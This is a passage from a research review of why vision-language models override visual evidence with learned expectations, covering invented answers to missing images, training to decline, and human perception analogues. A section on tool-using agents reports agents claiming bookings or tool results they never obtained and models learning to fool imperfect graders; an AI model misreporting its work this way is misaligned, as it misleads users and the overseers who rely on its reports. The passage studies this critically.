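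The method stops working where the underlying skill is poor. Examples helped less with four or five legs than with smaller numbers. Wang and colleagues also tried 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which a model can have no particular expectation. Examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others, including 10 and 15. Qwen3-VL's 4B and 8B versions gained less on altered pictures than the larger versions did. When examples don't help, the cause is unclear, because poor vision, poor counting and a prior too strong for sixteen examples to shift would all produce the same result.

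One of the five tasks also inflates the average. In the questions about direction, the ordinary pictures all showed objects facing front, back, left or right, and the altered ones all showed them facing up or down. The model may have learned from the examples mainly that "up" and "down" were possible answers. The 235B model gained most on this task, at 39.8 points.

### How many errors are of each kind

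In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) measured how often the evidence is lost and how often it is present but unused. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the right one could be read from the model's image vectors.

The VELens probe applies the language model head to the vectors inside the object's outline at every layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. For a yellow car, the score at each layer depends on how many rival colors rank below "yellow". A small classifier combines the scores from all the layers, and a second detector checks that the object itself has registered. The picture comes before the question in the sequence, so the question's wording cannot influence these vectors. On labeled test cases, the combined probe had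 an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

By this measure the right answer was readable in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (*m* / *n*)

*m* is how often the probe finds no evidence among the errors, and *n* is how often it finds none in the same pictures after the researchers add noise to the object. For LLaVA, *m* is 15.6%, and the published bound implies that *n* is about 69%. Dividing *m* by *n* gives 22.5%, so at least 77.5% of the errors had evidence that went unused. For Qwen, the figure is at least 61.0%.

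The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when noise has merely weakened it. Learned associations could violate this assumption. Tables are often wooden, so a model that has recognized a table may have vectors that point toward "wood" whether or not it encoded the grain. A positive probe result would then reflect only an expectation, though it would often be correct because these were ordinary photographs. For the same reason, the percentages may not carry over to pictures of three-legged peacocks. The expected answer is often correct in an ordinary photograph, so many of these errors cannot be cases of prior override.

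The researchers then made the models pay more attention to the object in question, which corrected 25.2% of the errors with readable evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained even when the models paid more attention to the right part of the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues got similarly modest gains from the same approach in CounterCount.

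### Readable by a probe, usable by the model

A recurring objection is that a probe can detect information the model cannot use. A researcher trains the probe to answer a single question, often with thousands of labeled examples, and tells it where to look. The model has to find the right patch by itself, extract the number or color, and carry it to the last position in a form that the remaining layers can turn into a word. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that the evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers of three models but had little effect on the output until the last layers.

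So part of the dispute is about where perception ends. If perceiving three legs just means recording them, the redrawn animals show that the models perceived them. If it includes arriving at "three", a model with a perfect encoder can still have poor perception, and the counting results suggest that many do. The demonstrations and the blocked vectors matter more than the probes because in those experiments the model's own computation produced the right answer. That is about the best evidence possible that the model could use the information, though only for the cases where it happened.

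The other limitation is that neither study covers small details, such as a distant sign or a hairline crack in an X-ray. Jiaang Li and colleagues deliberately chose features that encoders keep, and the masked objects in POPEv2 took up at least a twentieth of the picture.

Findings on fine details are mixed. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fail at fine visual comparisons even when the necessary information is present internally, and traces the problem to vocabulary. A model that has a name for what it sees uses the name instead of comparing visually, and otherwise it falls back on unreliable descriptions. Training on the specific task improved performance without relying on names, so the detail was usable. The vocabulary explanation cannot account for the peacock, since every model has a word for "three". But the results do mean that a failure on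 fine detail does not necessarily come from the encoder. The CLIP-blind pairs are clearer evidence of real loss, because the encoder turns two different pictures into nearly the same vectors, which leaves the later layers almost nothing to tell them apart.

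## Descriptions of images never supplied, and the view that training did not require looking

Leaving a picture out, rather than masking part of it, removes all of the visual evidence. Many models still answer as if they were looking at an image, when they could reply that there is none. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term *mirage* for a confident answer or description based on an image that nobody supplied. Later researchers also use the word for answers that treat the wrong image as the right one, such as a diagnosis based on another patient's X-ray.

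Mirages are relevant to the fourth explanation of prior override, that training never required the model to use the image. A model that had learned to answer from the question's wording alone would overlook a peacock's third leg for the same reason it would overlook a missing image.

### Confident answers with no image

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and license plates, and sent them to models without any picture. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The average mirage rate was over 60% for models from 2025 such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reported rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on a larger collection that included blank and unrelated images.

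The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object the image showed, one model described Saturn's rings, another the polar ice cap on Mars, and a third the craters of the Moon.

Mirages became more common when the prompt told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own chat interfaces flagged missing images more often than the versions that developers use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. That line falsely gives the model some evidence that an image was attached, so mirages after it are less surprising than mirages after a plain question.

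Prompts that demand an answer also make a model less likely to mention what is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, therefore records separately whether a model is right without the images and whether its response mentions that they are missing.

### What a score without images measures

Researchers were testing models without images long before anyone used the term "mirage." A model's score from the question alone is its *blind baseline*. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of testing to the early years of visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on a popular dataset could answer correctly from the text alone, which led to a balanced version that penalized guessing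 on yes-or-no questions. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues showed that models relied heavily on the usual pairings of questions and answers and did badly when those pairings changed between training and testing.

Asadi and colleagues ran a similar check on four leading models and six widely used tests. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figure for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end.

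This ratio overstates what models can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. A model with a perfect score on a yes-or-no test would keep 50% of that score without the images if it guessed at random. The table shows two models on three multiple-choice tests, using the published counts. The last column subtracts the random-guessing score from both accuracies before dividing.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept beyond guessing |
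|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

(Asadi and colleagues report that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests.)

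Even after the correction, the models answered many questions from text alone. Singla and colleagues found the opposite when they took 540 images from 21 existing tests and gave six smaller open-weight models the original questions. These six answered 40% to 69% of the questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them.

The format of the questions explains part of the difference. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions without the images. At least one model was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 69.9% expected if all five had guessed at random. The models' figure is lower partly because they sometimes declined or returned nothing. On open-ended questions, where luck helps much less, at least one model was right on 17.5%. The subject also matters, since having the image raised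 average accuracy by about 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM and by 77 points on a test about scanned documents.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model that cannot receive images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, leaving out the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same test, the model outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

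We can conclude little about radiologists from this result, because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. But it does show that a model can score well without any X-rays by using regularities in the questions and answer options. A vision-language model trained on such data could succeed the same way, as the fourth explanation describes.

To remove questions of this kind from existing tests, Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each test. Many of the dropped questions may still need the image, since if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

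Without the images, every model answered all of the remaining questions incorrectly, so these questions resemble counterfactual inputs that nobody had to alter. With the images restored, the three models scored 67% to 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so they clearly used the images there. On the remaining MicroVQA questions they scored 15% to 23%, about the same as guessing. They may have repeated their text-only answers, or they may have been unable to interpret the microscope images.

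### Why telling a model to guess lowered its score

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked it to make its best guess. The model had the same information about each question as before, but its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

They suggest that the model works in two ways. When it treats its answer as a guess, it reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the text, such as an implausible answer option. When it responds as if it had an image, it makes up one that fits an answer, drawing on subtler patterns learned from similar questions. In support, they found that naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

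But memorization could also explain that finding, and more simply. Many of these test questions are public, so a model may have memorized some of them. Adding a sentence about a missing image makes the prompt less like the training data, so the model may be less likely to produce a memorized answer, whether or not it imagines a picture. The added instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write out its reason for the answer. The experiment used one model and one wording, so it cannot separate these possibilities, and Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as an inference.

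Test designers often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess. Whatever the cause of this result, it means that method will miss some of those questions.

### What ignoring the image costs in training

Ahmed and colleagues turned the claim that training did not require looking into a calculation. A model in training receives a penalty for each answer, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The researchers compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it, and show that their average penalties differ by:

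cost of ignoring the image = *H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

*H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer given what comes after the bar. The difference in entropy is therefore the information the image adds once the model has the question.

Suppose that the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time, and that the image always shows which answer is correct. A model that uses the image correctly has a loss of zero. The best model that ignores the image gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no". Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. That average would be 0.08 bits if 99% of the answers were "yes", and 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

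This shows only that training can offer little reward for looking. Even at 99%, a model that looks does better, so enough training could in principle teach it to look. Ahmed and colleagues therefore add an idea from earlier research on other neural networks. They argue that the language model has already learned so much from text when it first receives images that it can predict most answers early on, which leaves few errors for the visual components to learn from.

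The argument works best for details that have a usual value. In the earlier example, the prior odds of a peacock having two legs were 999 to 1. Once a model has identified the animal as a peacock, counting the legs in the picture would reduce its loss by only about 0.01 bits per question. Recognizing the peacock reduces the loss far more. Training could thus produce a model that uses the image to identify the bird but not to count its legs. This would fit the results of VLMBias, where models recognized every animal and almost never counted an extra leg.

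It is wrong to say that vision-language models in general learned to ignore the image. Before doing any training of their own, Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, on 64 of their training questions. The right image made the correct answer about 140 times as probable as a blank image did, averaged on a log scale.

### Filling in the likeliest image

A model that relies on images could still produce mirages, and the second half of the argument explains how. Ordinary training pairs each question with its own image. Nothing in training determines how the model should respond to a question with no image, or with the wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

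probability of an answer with no image = sum over possible images of (probability of the image given the question × probability of the answer given that image and the question)

They then simplify this by saying that the model fills in the single likeliest image and answers about it.

The idea could explain one of the odder results in *Mirage*. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they never supplied, including a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diagnoses of disease together clearly outnumbered it, and these included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment.

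According to Ahmed and colleagues, this happens because images tend to enter training collections when they show something noteworthy. People seldom publish a photograph of an unremarkable mole, for example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned to expect 40% of brain scans to be normal and 15% to show each of four diseases. Averaging over these images would produce a disease 60% of the time, even though "normal" would be the most common answer. If the model always filled in the most likely image, it would answer "normal" every time. The spread of diagnoses therefore fits the full formula better than the simplified version.

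However, nobody has checked this account against the actual share of diseased scans in a training set, and the prompt's wording is another possible explanation. It was written as if the user had attached one image of their own, and it asked for a "final diagnosis". People who have a scan and want a diagnosis are more likely than most to be ill. Not every invented scan showed disease. When asked simply to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality.

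### Training models to decline

If mirages occur because training never covers missing images, adding such cases should reduce them. Ahmed and colleagues made four training examples from each of 3,000 questions:

1. the right image, with the correct answer
2. a black image
3. a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray
4. an unrelated image

For the last three, the model had to learn to say that it could not answer from that image. The researchers trained ten models this way, some several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. They tested the models on 1,000 new questions, again with all four kinds of image. An AI judge counted an answer as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image showed.

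The mirage rate fell in every run, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% afterwards. The judge somewhat overestimates these rates. In one run where people also labeled a sample of the responses, the estimated rate fell from 39.4% to 11.8% after training. Training on nine subject areas also reduced mirages in the tenth, so the models had learned more than a list of topics on which to decline.

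Training also makes the models decline more valid images. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model wrongly declined 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images, compared with 2.6% before training. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most. One run of a second model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but wrongly declined 44.3% of valid images. Some of the improvement therefore comes from declining more often in general rather than from better distinguishing which images are valid.

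Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest. In the four Qwen runs, the mirage rate fell on average from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on unrelated images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. A model can detect a black image without using the question, but to detect a wrong X-ray it has to compare the question with the details of the image.

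### Which parts of the theory the training supported

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples to find out which ones mattered. The first three columns of numbers show mirage rates.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Unrelated image | Valid images wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
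| Valid and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid and black images, plus random wrong images | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

These results support the idea that training leaves a gap. Learning to decline on black images did not help with wrong images, and learning to decline unanswerable questions about valid images did not prevent mirages. Further training on valid images alone more than doubled the overall mirage rate. However, this may be because the correct answers in the training data were only a few words long, which may have taught the model to give short answers without comment. An instruction to answer directly similarly doubled the untrained model's mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%.

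The results do not support the first half of the theory as an explanation of mirages. If models produce mirages because training penalizes ignoring the image too lightly, a heavier penalty should make mirages less common. Ahmed and colleagues designed an extra penalty that a model can minimize only by assigning the correct answer a higher probability with the right image than with wrong ones. In an early study with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this worked as intended on the 64 training questions. The correct answer went from being about 140 times as probable with the right image as with a blank one to about 170,000 times as probable. Yet the mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%.

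The researchers had predicted this penalty would not be enough, because it never teaches the model how to respond when the image is blank. The final method used a simpler version of the penalty as a first stage, before the training to decline. On its own, that stage raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. In the early study, adding it before the training to decline made no measurable difference.

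They had also expected wrong images of the same kind to be the critical training examples, since only the details distinguish them from the right image. But wrong images chosen at random worked just as well.

### Missing images and expected details

A mirage and a wrong leg count both draw their content from what usually accompanies the question or the scene, but they differ under the odds rule. With no image, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a model that has to answer can do no better than the prior answer. It has no evidence to override, and its error is to present that answer as something it saw. Some cases lie in between. For example, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that models often claim to see an essential part that researchers have edited out of a photograph.

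A mirage is harder to identify when there is an image, because the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is withheld, as Ma and colleagues did to find prior answers. The comparison is only approximate, since a model that uses the image will often give the same answer as it would without it.

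*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models' reports of expected details depend on seeing an image. The researchers asked seven open-weight models yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. Without the photographs, accuracy was close to chance and the models showed little preference for "yes". The researchers then selected photographs that did contain the object and blacked it out. On images from POPE, the models still said the object was there 67% to 94% of the time. The blacked-out area kept the object's outline, which could reveal what it was. When a black rectangle hid the outline too, the rate was still 44% to 84%. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

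The questions alone had not produced a preference for "yes", so the rest of the scene must have produced it. Models that had learned to ignore images could not make this error, because a model has to recognize a baseball field before it can predict a glove. Training therefore did teach these models to use the scene, even if it failed to teach them other things.

Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the questions when heavy noise covered the photograph, but never when there was no photograph. Gemma 3 12B behaved almost identically. So a model that can detect when a picture is too damaged to use may still fail to detect that no picture was supplied.

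Training results give further reason to treat the two errors separately. The method that cut mirages so sharply barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of whether answers depend on the picture (56.2% before and 56.7% after). Training on LRV-Instruction, a dataset that teaches models to reject false claims about valid images, still left a mirage rate of 73.9%. If a single tendency to answer without using the image caused both errors, correcting one should have reduced the other more.

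### Agents that report results they never obtained

AI agents make a similar error when they act through tools such as web browsers and databases. In one run documented by *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights clicked a button and waited, but did not take the snapshot it needed to see the resulting page. It said "Perfect!" and described the page anyway. It then added two flights to a real calendar as "confirmed" and told the user the booking was complete, without verifying this.

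A learned expectation is a plausible explanation. Clicking the last button on a booking site usually leads to a confirmation page, so the agent may have described that page, much as a model describes the scan that normally accompanies a question when no scan was supplied. But a single run cannot show why the agent did this.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found many cases whose cause is easier to trace. Thirteen models, most of them now old, answered questions with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs reported a tool's result although no tool had run. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs in which no tool ran, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer in a single response, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool.

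Gurram writes that the answer then "states the result the model expected". This is very close to describing a missing image, because the model fills a gap with something that would normally be there. However, the software helped to create the gap, since Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's own tool-calling format. Gurram also did not compare the invented results with the model's guesses when told it has no tool, which would be the equivalent of a blind baseline.

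Other false reports have little to do with expecting a particular result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up fictional records, such as a bank account balance, with tools that always failed. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. Some of these answers stated an invented balance. Others repeated garbled text, such as "#Zx!!", as if it were the balance, though it looks nothing like one. At most, the model expected a successful lookup to return an answer.

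*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly traces fabrication to agents that accept faulty data without noticing the problem when they first receive it. Yet the model in Sethi and colleagues' study could usually recognize a failure. When it had to state before answering whether the lookup had succeeded, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% overall.

A third possibility is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that its earlier o3 model sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. The card suggests that models can learn to fool imperfect graders, because answers that look successful earn a high reward. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were impossible or lacked something essential, and rewarded it for admitting this. The table shows how often OpenAI classified responses as deceptive.

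| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

The three rates fell together, but this is weak evidence of a common cause, because the new training covered all three situations. The improvement in the first row may also be narrower than it appears, since GPT-5 was among the models whose mirage rates averaged over 60% in *Mirage*. The two studies used different questions and different definitions of the error.

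Explanations based on expectation and on reward predict different reports for tasks that usually fail, such as running a large program for the first time. An agent that skipped the test run and reported the usual outcome would say the program had crashed. If it had instead learned to appear successful, it would say the program worked.

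## The view that relying on expectations is often right

A model that says every peacock has two legs is almost never wrong, because three-legged peacocks are rare. A model can also misperceive its input, and on ordinary inputs it can easily make more mistakes by relying on perception than by relying on expectation. On this view, many of the errors described so far are side effects of a good policy.

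The peacock example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose again that one peacock picture in 1,000 shows three legs, and that a model mistakes two legs for three, or three for two, in 1 of every 101 pictures. A count of three is then 100 times as likely for a three-legged bird as for a two-legged one. Among 100,000 pictures, 100 show three legs. A model that always reported its count would get 99 of these right, but it would also count three legs on about 989 two-legged birds. It would make about 990 errors in total, while a model that always answered "2" would make 100. On a benchmark made up only of three-legged birds, the first model would score 99% and the second 0%.

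The advantage of relying on expectations disappears as perception improves. If the model miscounted only once in 10,001 pictures, trusting the count would cause about 10 errors, while always answering "2" would still cause 100.

*Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* (2019) argues that the object detectors of its time could be improved by using people's expectations about scenes. It also warns that if every kitchen in the training pictures has a microwave oven, a network may learn the kitchen as part of what a microwave looks like. People often see a scene both with and without an object, which lets them learn the two separately. A model that hasn't learned them separately can't weigh the object's appearance against the scene.

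### People who overlook the unexpected

Human perception also relies on expectations, as Helmholtz proposed. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* (2021) gives the example of looking for a pen on a desk rather than on the floor. But this habit also makes it easy to miss objects whose size does not fit the scene.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured that downside in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 in a single session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference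 that could be due to chance.

The odds rule justifies some of this caution, because the prior odds of cancer were about 1 to 99 in the clinic and even in the session. But a greater readiness to report cancer probably wasn't the only change. If the radiologists had seen equally well both times, a standard model of such decisions implies that false alarms would have risen to about 42%. They may also have searched more thoroughly when they knew that cancers were common. (The comparison is rough, since the clinic and the session differed in more than the number of cancers.)

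Laboratory studies that vary only how often a target appears show the same pattern, with misses rising from 10% to as much as 30–40% when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues review this research in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) and attribute the increase mainly to people requiring more evidence before they report a target. In several of the studies they cite, the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their answers. People learn from feedback that targets are rare, much as a model learns from training that peacocks have two legs.

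A more famous experiment is a poorer comparison because its participants missed something they had not been asked to find. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 20 failed to report a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term *inattentional blindness* for cases like this, where people miss something unexpected that their task does not require them to notice. A question about a peacock's legs does require noticing the legs, and people who had two seconds to look at VLMBias's altered animals counted the legs correctly about 94% of the time.

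### When models follow the text instead

Models do not always favor what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, then asked about the same fact. The 450 questions fell into three equal groups based on how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

In a second version of the test, the model answered the question on its own before receiving the sentence, which came with a remark that a new source disagreed. A third version used 100 questions, and its prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

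| Model | Sentence alone, well-known subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
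| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

When given the false sentence alone, four of the five models accepted it almost every time. This is partly because they didn't know some of the answers, since they could answer only 40% to 62% of all the questions without help. But in another version, GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, even though the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer.

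The models resisted more when the subject was well known, which fits the odds rule, because a stronger prior should take more evidence to overturn. The near-total acceptance in the first column is harder to defend, since one unsourced sentence is poor evidence about who directed a famous film. The models gave their expectations too little weight if the question was about the world, but answered correctly if it was about the sentence. The prompt allowed either reading, and the last column shows that three of the models could almost completely ignore the sentence when told to.

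These results show that learned expectations do not override the input in every setting. But they are weak evidence about the peacock example, because a sentence that states the answer is easier for a model to use than a picture.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task. They first found claims that each of six models consistently supported, such as the claim that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then supplied passages that agreed with the claim, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves) or contradicted it absurdly (a dance party made them).

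Passages that contradicted what the models had learned made little difference when the task was to copy the relevant sentence. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse with contradictory passages, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on the absurd ones. When they had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd.

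It makes sense for a plausible claim to have more influence than an absurd one when the source is in doubt, but here the instructions specified which source to use. GPT-5.2's learned knowledge interfered with its answers about the passage, and the passage interfered with its answers about what it had learned. A policy of trusting expectations would produce only the first kind of error.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the plausible passage several times in the prompt, which made models more likely to answer from it when the task was to do so. Repetition adds no evidence, so it should not change the answer of a model that weighs evidence soundly, though it might help a model that missed the passage the first time.

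### Whether reliance depends on the strength of the evidence

If models use expectations soundly, they should rely on them most when the evidence is poor and less as the evidence improves. Several studies have examined the related question of how models weigh two sources of different quality.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, showed six open models a colored shape along with a text that gave it a different color. They made the image harder by shrinking or partly covering the shape, and the text harder by replacing a plain statement with a clue, such as that the square is the color of a morpho butterfly's wings. They then measured the entropy *H* of each model's answer with only the text and with only the image:

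relative uncertainty = 2 × (*H* with text − *H* with image) / (*H* with text + *H* with image)

The result ranges from −2, when only the image leaves the model uncertain, to 2, when only the text does. In all six models, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as this number rose. The Qwen models also tended to follow the image even when the text was somewhat easier for them, while the LLaVA models were close to neutral or leaned toward the text.

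A model that weighs its sources well shifts its reliance between them in the right direction and by the right amount. Xie and Alanwar had six models estimate the position of a marker on a ruler from a picture blurred to different degrees and a sentence that gave a range. They used each model's errors with each source alone to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give the picture. All six models gave the picture more weight when the ideal observer would, but their weights rose only 11% to 82% as steeply as the ideal observer's. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, so the models often took their answer from the text instead of combining the two sources.

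Both experiments set one part of the prompt against another. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* comes closer to testing a prior, because its nine models estimated a series of lengths and distances and could form an expectation from the earlier ones. The researchers checked whether the models relied more on this expectation when the images were blurred or when they had seen more examples. The more accurate models generally did so more consistently, though the score counts only the direction of each change, not its size. But an accurate model could still weight its sources badly. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from a written description, but when it also had a picture, which it read much less well, it gave the picture too much weight.

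The evidence is less favorable to this view for expectations learned in training. In Xie and Alanwar's recolored photographs, the influence of an object's usual color did not grow in absolute terms as the displayed color faded. Larger images in VLMBias and warnings about altered images in CounterCount helped only slightly. Yet such a warning should greatly lower the prior odds that an animal is ordinary. The radiologists, by comparison, missed less than half as many cancers once they knew cancers were common.

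Weak perception could explain why larger images and warnings helped so little, since neither is much use to a model that cannot detect the extra leg. The defense would then hold in a limited sense, because the usual answer would be a reasonable guess given what the model could see, and the error would come from its vision.

The argument that relying on expectations is often right does not justify the effect of order, because the order of two passages is no evidence about which is true. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave 13 models two passages that contradicted each other and the model's own knowledge, one as text and the other as a picture of text. On one of its two datasets, 8 of the 13 models changed which format they favored when the order was swapped, and 7 of those 8 favored whichever came last. When InternVL3-8B consistently followed one of the passages,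 it chose the picture about 3% of the time if the picture came first and 79% if it came last.

### What the question asks for

Even an accurate prior about peacocks may be the wrong one for a question about a particular picture. People seldom ask how many legs are visible on a peacock unless something looks odd. Suppose they are 100 times as likely to ask about a three-legged bird as about an ordinary one. The question alone lowers the odds of two legs from 999:1 to about 10:1. If the evidence in the picture favors three legs by 100:1, three legs becomes about 91% probable.

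The person asking may also count the expectation twice. They already know that peacocks have two legs. If the model used the same fact to reach its answer, they may take "2" as independent confirmation even though the picture suggested otherwise.

Defenders can reply that altered pictures are rare outside benchmarks. This is a fair point, since a bias rate of 76% on VLMBias is almost no evidence of how often ordinary users encounter the error. But the error's rarity would not settle how much it matters. About 3 in 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, so a program that called every one healthy would be right 99.7% of the time and never find a tumor. Evans and colleagues call people's caution about reporting rare events "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, but doubt that it is in medical screening.

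The odds rule gives a probability, and the right response depends on how bad each mistake would be. A 9% chance that a peacock has a third leg is too small to change the answer, but the same chance of a tumor is more than enough reason to look again.

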